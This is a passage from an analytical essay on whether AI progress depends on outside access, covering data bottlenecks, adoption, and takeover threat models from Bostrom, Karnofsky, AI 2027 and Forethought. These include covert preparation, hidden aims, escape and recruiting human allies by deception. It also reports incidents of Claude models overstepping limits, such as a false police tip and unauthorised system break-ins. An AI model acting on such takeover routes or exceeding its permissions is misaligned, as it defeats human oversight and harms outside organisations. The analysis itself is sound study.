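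Patel also reports a study of training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Reed likewise credits data with much of the industry's progress, but improving data does not always depend on the outside world. In the study, the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter existing text and to generate new text, and they could do both without expertise in any other field. However, the study covered only the first stage of training. Patel had written in June that, for particular professional skills, labs need at least hundreds of human experts to produce examples and marking schemes.

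Mathematics shows how fast a skill can grow when a computer can check the work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The AI could find out whether an argument worked without a journal or university first recognising it as a mathematician.

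The models learned from centuries of human mathematics, so the outside world still supplied their starting point. They are also better at some parts of mathematics than others. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, where a lab mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Trying enormous numbers of ideas could be very valuable there, even without new theory.

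These results helped change his mind. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to give AI that ability. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics is good evidence that capability can grow very fast without institutional access, but it doesn't favor Reed's view or Davidson's, because both would predict it. Reed expects AI to do well at text-based tasks whose results a lab can check. A better test would be a skill that depends on outside feedback, such as negotiation. If a lab improved its algorithms without collecting new negotiation data, and its models then learned to negotiate from a handful of real cases, Davidson's view would look much stronger.

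An election is the hardest of the three for an AI in a data centre. An AI that advised 1,000 campaigns would get 1,000 results, many from places where one side was always going to win. It could also study polls, speeches and past results, and Davidson could fairly reply that human politicians become skilled after only a few campaigns. But those politicians have also spent decades among voters, and Reed and Davidson disagree about whether an efficient learner could replace those decades with reading.

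An AI that never learned to win elections could still speed up AI research, so Reed's argument counts against a software explosion only if research itself depends on experience that the lab lacks. Reed thinks it does, and in the Transformer article he lists research taste, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Of these, only chipmaking clearly belongs to other companies. The lab already has the rest, though much of it is in employees' heads and some of it takes months to show results. The need for this experience could delay an explosion, but mostly because it takes time to collect, not because outsiders refuse to share it.

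### Whether the AI needs standing or the lab needs data

To learn skills that do require outside experience, an AI needs someone to give it access, but it doesn't need formal standing of its own. A customer can let it use an account in the customer's name and agree by contract that the lab may train on the records. For example, a political consultant could sign such a contract, use an AI throughout a campaign, and give the lab the records afterwards. The AI would then learn from the election result without being a candidate or a party to the contract.

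It is much less certain that customers will agree. Davidson says that AI companies currently win over businesses by promising never to train on their data. Many companies earn their profits from knowledge that competitors lack, and those competitors could end up using a model trained on it. He expects AI companies to be able to pay more for the data than it is worth to its owners, but he gives an example in which no deal lasts. Three companies in the sandwich business each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company has the only knowledge that is still scarce and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, so no pair wants to sell alone. If all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by refusing and taking the $4.

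Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on a company's data works only for that company. These deals protect the company's secrets but give up the pooling that would make Patel's explosion so fast. A lab could also start its own business, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras, as Reed suggests. The lab would then own the data, but this would be very expensive, and it would need the same kinds of permits and staff as any other manufacturer. Data is scarce in all these cases, and the lab or its customers have the standing that helps to obtain it.

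Having its own standing might still help an AI learn a few skills, because people respond to a speaker's role as well as to the words. A manager learns how staff react to orders partly by having the authority to give them. An AI that drafts orders for a human manager can see whether the staff comply, but it learns how they treat the manager, not how they would treat the AI. The same may apply to Luna, an AI agent that manages a store in San Francisco and has lost contact with some suppliers who stopped replying. If they stopped because Luna is software, it would learn less about negotiating with suppliers than a person in the same job, though it would learn a good deal about negotiating without standing.

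## Deployment, power acquisition and takeover

A lack of standing may deprive an AI of some experience of dealing with suppliers, but it is a much greater obstacle when the AI's job is to change something outside the lab. If a model designs a better drug, doctors must still test it, a regulator must approve it and patients must be willing to take it. Anthropic expects AI to greatly speed up AI development, but doubts that the rest of the world would keep pace.

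### What would not change at once

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. It writes that this alone would not suggest an immediate change in how industry produces goods, how societies organise themselves or how markets work. More intelligence doesn't let people find out early what a drug does over decades of use, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or become old friends with strangers within days. Anthropic expects bottlenecks like these to determine how fast most people feel the change, however quickly the lab works.

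Of these examples, only the election is strictly a limit on access, because its date holds only as long as people follow the constitution, while observing a drug's effects over thirty years takes thirty years no matter who has access. If AI research began to accelerate on the day of a US presidential election, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that took six months, and r stayed there, software efficiency would double about 18 times before the next election, a gain of more than 200,000-fold. r would probably fall before then, but even a much smaller gain would be large for one presidential term.

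Anthropic claims only that the change would not be immediate. In the same essay, it expects self-improving AI to begin transforming other sciences, and robotics to follow quickly. It also expects major changes even if models stopped improving today. One early sign is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a few weeks. Patching flaws has now replaced finding them as the slow part of defending software. A model can search code as fast as its chips allow, but the owner of a hospital's computer system has to agree to the repair, test it and schedule it.

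### Adoption and productivity outside the labs

By some measures AI has already spread very fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. On GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software projects, developers recorded about one billion changes to code in all of 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, roughly 14 times the 2025 rate.

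National productivity has made no such jump. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. In October METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Together, these findings could mean that AI is advancing quickly inside the labs while institutions hold it back everywhere else, but they don't establish that.

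That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. METR estimated how fast models improve, while the Bureau measures the output of millions of businesses, most of which have little to do with software. If an industry that makes up 3% of the economy doubled its output per hour and nothing else changed, the national figure would rise by only 3%. If AI made firms with a tenth of the country's output 5% more productive, it would add half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without AI.

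Slow productivity growth could also have causes other than limited access. The models on sale last summer may not have been good enough at most jobs, or workers may not have learned how to use them. Firms also often spend time and money reorganising before a new technology raises output, which lowers measured productivity at first. In national statistics, a bank that limits its AI agents' access by forbidding them to move money looks the same as a bank whose agents aren't capable enough and make too many mistakes.

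A better test would be to give the same model to similar firms and vary only what they let it do. If output rose sharply where the model could place orders and approve refunds, but barely rose where it could only draft them for someone else to approve, permissions would be the main obstacle.

### Where takeover depends on other people

In a takeover, an AI or a few people using AI gain control of a society against the will of nearly everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account, which has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that can contribute to its own design. Second, the AI becomes better at this than the researchers and rapidly improves itself. Third, in a phase of covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and hides its aims because people could still stop it. Fourth, it acts openly because it is now too strong for people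 to stop.

Bostrom's sequence of events assumes something like the separation claim, because most of the AI's growth comes before it needs anything from the outside world. It needs recognition mainly in the covert phase, when its keepers decide how far to trust it and what to connect it to. Bostrom supposes that it might persuade them or escape without their consent. In either case, its large lead in ability makes up for its lack of standing.

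Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) doesn't rely on such a lead. It supposes that AI systems are about as able as people and that, for whatever reason, they coordinate to overthrow humanity. Whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Chan and colleagues' more recent estimate, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, suggests that several hundred million may be too high. But 20 million would still be about ten times the size of those forces.

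These copies run on somebody else's computers, and the owner can switch them off. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate safely. Human allies could rent or buy it for them. Since it would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger. The copies might also stay on a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work, or make a deal with a government. In each case, the AI would rely on the legal standing of others because it has none of its own.

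In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander co-wrote, governments give the AI most of the access it needs to take over. A fictional American company finds evidence that its best model has aims of its own. In one of the two endings, the people in charge keep using the model anyway because they fear losing their lead over China. The model designs a successor loyal to it, and this successor becomes an adviser to the company and then to the government. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI can build factories and robots without the usual red tape. The AI turns on humanity only when the robots can run the economy without people. The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows unusually clearly how many people would have to agree to give the AI more access.

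Forethought's study *AI-enabled coups* (2025) is about human leaders who already hold positions of authority. A general or head of state who wants to seize power has always needed thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. If AI could do their jobs, that check would weaken. The dangers the study describes are that leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to themselves, insiders could give a system secret loyalties, and small groups could have exclusive access to the most capable models.

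Searle's distinction between a knife and a banknote helps explain the danger. A general's authority over human soldiers is like the banknote, since it lasts only as long as they treat the general as their commander. A system built to obey whoever holds certain credentials is more like the knife, because it works whether or not people accept the holder's authority. Replacing soldiers with such systems turns the general's standing into operational access, which other people may be unable to withdraw.

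The risks of human coups and AI takeovers also overlap. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempted a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to control it.

| Account | Step that needs recognition | Who supplies the standing | When others could still refuse |
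|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Getting from an isolated computer to the outside world | The AI's keepers, unless it gets out without them | Until the AI is strong enough to act openly |
| Karnofsky | Holding property that nobody will shut down | Human allies, or a company that has been deceived | Whenever the authorities learn who really uses it, if they are not afraid to attack it |
| *AI 2027* | Advising leaders, building factories and robots | The company, then the American and Chinese governments | Until robots can run the economy |
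| Forethought | Putting loyal AI into armies and government offices | Leaders who already hold the posts | Until the leader no longer needs human staff |

In these accounts, the AI never needs its own bank account or signature. The fact that software can't own land or sign a lease therefore doesn't rule out a takeover. A skeptic would also have to show that people who can do these things won't do them for the AI, and that the AI can't get far unless they do.

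### Whether better planning brings control

Boaz Barak, who agreed with Chollet that influence takes more than intelligence, later developed a related argument with Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering, but denied that this would make it better at running a company or a country. In their view, the real contest would be between an AI with long-term plans of its own and humans helped by powerful AI systems built for short-term tasks, such as designing a bridge.

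Their main reason is that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one for the next few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the seasonal average. Politics and business involve many people who are hard to predict, so an elaborate ten-year strategy might have little advantage over a sensible rule of thumb.

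As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of large companies about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, one would expect the top 0.1% of scorers to become the chief executives and mayors.

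They also doubt that training can easily produce long-term planners. A system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions learns nothing from attempts that fail partway. If each action has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, about 37% of attempts survive 100 actions, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. A company board would also have little reason to obey an "AI CEO" whose strategy nobody could explain, when it could ask an AI adviser for suggestions and judge each one by its likely effect on sales or market share.

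The Swedish scores support the skeptics' view that greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring greater power. But voters and boards choose leaders for many reasons, so the scores don't show what a much better planner could do after getting the job. They also don't measure abilities outside the human range. One commenter responding to Barak and Edelman objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while they have to rule out all of them. Another pointed out that scientists also pursue long-term programmes. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

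Part of the technical case is out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but labs have since made it central to training. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later it could complete 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is still short compared with a plan to run a country. If the length kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. However, METR has found models weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers, and planning a political campaign is very open-ended.

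Even if the argument about planning is correct, it doesn't address Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems win by numbers and coordination. In Barak and Edelman's contest, the humans rely on short-term AI, whereas Karnofsky imagines that many of the systems people are trying to use would join the AI side. Much therefore depends on whether short-term AI keeps working for its users. Barak and Edelman think it would, because training a system to do well on each separate task doesn't encourage it to develop a goal that spans many tasks.

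The difference between an AI adviser and an AI chief executive may also shrink with use. If a director accepts every suggestion for five years because they have always worked, the director still has the formal authority but the AI makes the decisions. The adviser model's safeguard is that people can check the AI's reasons, and it disappears if they stop checking.

### Authority that people lend

Ordinary commerce suggests that institutions give AI systems authority considerably faster as the systems become more capable. The skeptics' argument about power assumes instead that institutions move at their own pace and that greater capability speeds them up only a little. A shop might let an agent that gets 90% of refunds right draft them for a clerk, and let one that gets 99.9% right pay customers directly. The shop would give the more accurate agent this authority to save money, without the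 agent having persuaded or deceived anyone.

Some authority is harder to lend to an AI because the law may reserve the post for a human, as it generally does for judges and presidents. An AI can still write the judgment or the speech, but a person has to adopt it and can refuse to. The protection this gives depends on how often people refuse.

Authority lent to an AI also differs from ownership because the lender can take it back, as OpenAI did when it stopped its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn. A hospital that had let an AI schedule every operation for years, and no longer employed anyone who knew how to do it, would find it much harder to go eleven days without the AI. So greater capability can weaken the limit, first by giving people a reason to hand over authority and later by making it harder to take back.

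### People whom an AI pays or persuades

An AI that can't get authority from an institution might look for individuals who will act for it. Barak and Edelman are skeptical about how much intelligence helps in persuading people. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee success.

But a dog's owner has to persuade that one dog, whereas an AI could try many people. If it asked a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 allies. If one in 1,000 reported it, there would also be 1,000 reports. Allies and reports both grow in proportion to the number of people asked, so a more persuasive AI would benefit more from needing to ask fewer people than from being able to ask many.

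Allies are also unreliable. An AI without legal standing can't sue a person who takes its money and keeps the building it paid for, and the person has just as little protection if the AI breaks its promises. Karnofsky's list of ways an AI might keep people's cooperation includes threats and deception as well as genuine offers. Human criminals can use all of these methods too, and they manage to rent property and hire help but seldom take over countries. This is only partly reassuring, because AIs could number in the millions and all work around the clock, unlike the members of any criminal organisation so far.

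### Action that needs nobody's recognition

Some actions work whether or not anyone accepts the actor's right to perform them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several such actions by Anthropic's models, and one that depended on being believed.

That incident took place on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip went into the site's records marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

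Claude Haiku needed no standing to send the tip, because the form accepts messages from anyone, but the tip could affect an investigation only if a reader trusted it. This fits the skeptics' view only loosely, because nobody has said why the site treated the tip as spam, and it might have done the same with a tip invented by a person. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and was not trying to mislead a detective. A more capable model that was trying to might write a tip that a detective would take seriously.

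In other cases, Claude gained access without having to convince anyone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude ran commands on a university's server by exploiting a software flaw, and got data from a state agency's database, which released it even though Claude had not paid the agency's required fee. More seriously, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake made this untrue.

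Anthropic says the cases in the October report had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo notes that the company investigated itself and did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show that models sometimes act without permission, but not how often.

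Greater capability probably weakens access limits most on this route, since a better model can find more ways around a technical barrier. It also helps defenders. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with short-term AI could build far more systems with mathematically proven security. But defenders need institutional standing more than attackers do. An attacker has to find only one flaw, while a defender who finds 10,000, as Mythos Preview did, must get the owners of all the affected systems to install repairs, so slow institutions can hinder defenders as well as attackers.

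A model with access to every computer network would still depend on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. An AI trying to keep itself running would have reason to wait until it no longer needed people before acting against them, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Building the factories it would need takes years and is hard without land, materials and somebody's permission. This dependence on people offers less protection against a human leader who wants power, because the leader expects to keep the power stations and their staff.

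### Capability that outsiders can't see

If AI capability grows quickly and access to it grows slowly, more and more of what AI can do will stay inside the lab. Outsiders usually learn what AI can do from products, prices and changes at work. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it. If research went ten times as fast, the same delay would leave the public behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

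Outsiders would also see progress in larger steps. Suppose a lab releases a model every three months and keeps that schedule as its research becomes ten times faster. Each release would then contain as much progress as two and a half years of research at the old pace. People who predicted the next release from the previous one would badly underestimate it, even though progress inside the lab had been gradual.

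The lab might keep a breakthrough secret because the news could bring rivals more investment, frighten the public or lead a government to take control. Secrecy might get easier as AI replaces staff, since a company can monitor everything its agents write and an agent can't resign and talk to a newspaper. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but one that serves customers looks much like one that runs research agents. An employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun would be hard to distinguish from the many people who have exaggerated AI's progress. In *AI 2027*, the public finds out from a leaked memo.

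A company that still needs investors, customers and new staff would struggle to attract them if it kept its work completely secret. It seems more likely that outsiders would know roughly what the company was doing but misjudge how far it had gone.

Even the lab may not know what its model has done. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. Its first search had missed the records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident as serious. The wider search was thorough by ordinary standards, but it came seven months after the break-in.

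A lab's leaders could get advice on law, strategy or public opinion from models far better than those available to courts, competitors and legislators. Unlike the models, they also control a company that can sign contracts, hire lawyers and speak to ministers. The more slowly AI spreads outside the lab, the longer this advantage lasts. Access limits therefore constrain an AI most when it acts alone, less when it works for a company, and least when it works for a government. Forethought's study recommends giving several parties, including those who oversee the lab, access to the lab's strongest capabilities so that no small group has them to itself.

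### Whether the delay gives people time

A more hopeful view is that slow access is what society needs. If an AI or its owner has to obtain land, permits, contracts and customers before it can do much, each request gives somebody a chance to notice and refuse. People could use the delay to test the models, strengthen their computer systems and pass laws. Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI as a normal technology is reassuring largely for this reason.

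Karnofsky thinks slow deployment would in many ways be more dangerous, because in a world with few AI systems, a single AI that copied itself widely would have little competition for server space. He probably underrates the benefits of slow adoption, which would leave fewer robots, weapons and offices for an AI to control, and more people who still knew how to run things without it. But he has a good argument against expecting gradual warning signs. In revolutions and civil wars, people who have been biding their time can start fighting suddenly when they see a chance of winning. AI systems waiting for such a chance would mostly behave well until then, so a long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety.

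The people who have to respond also work through institutions. Countries have verified limits on other technologies, as in the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that they took decades to build the necessary methods and trust. An AI lab can also prepare before it asks for anything, while a legislature seldom starts until it knows there is a problem.

Suppose it takes three years to turn a new capability into power outside the lab, because doing so requires building factories. If outsiders learn of the capability after seven months and need two years to pass and enforce a law, they finish with five months to spare. If they learn of it after a year, they have no time to spare. If the lab's leaders already hold enough authority to act within six months, the law comes too late in both cases.
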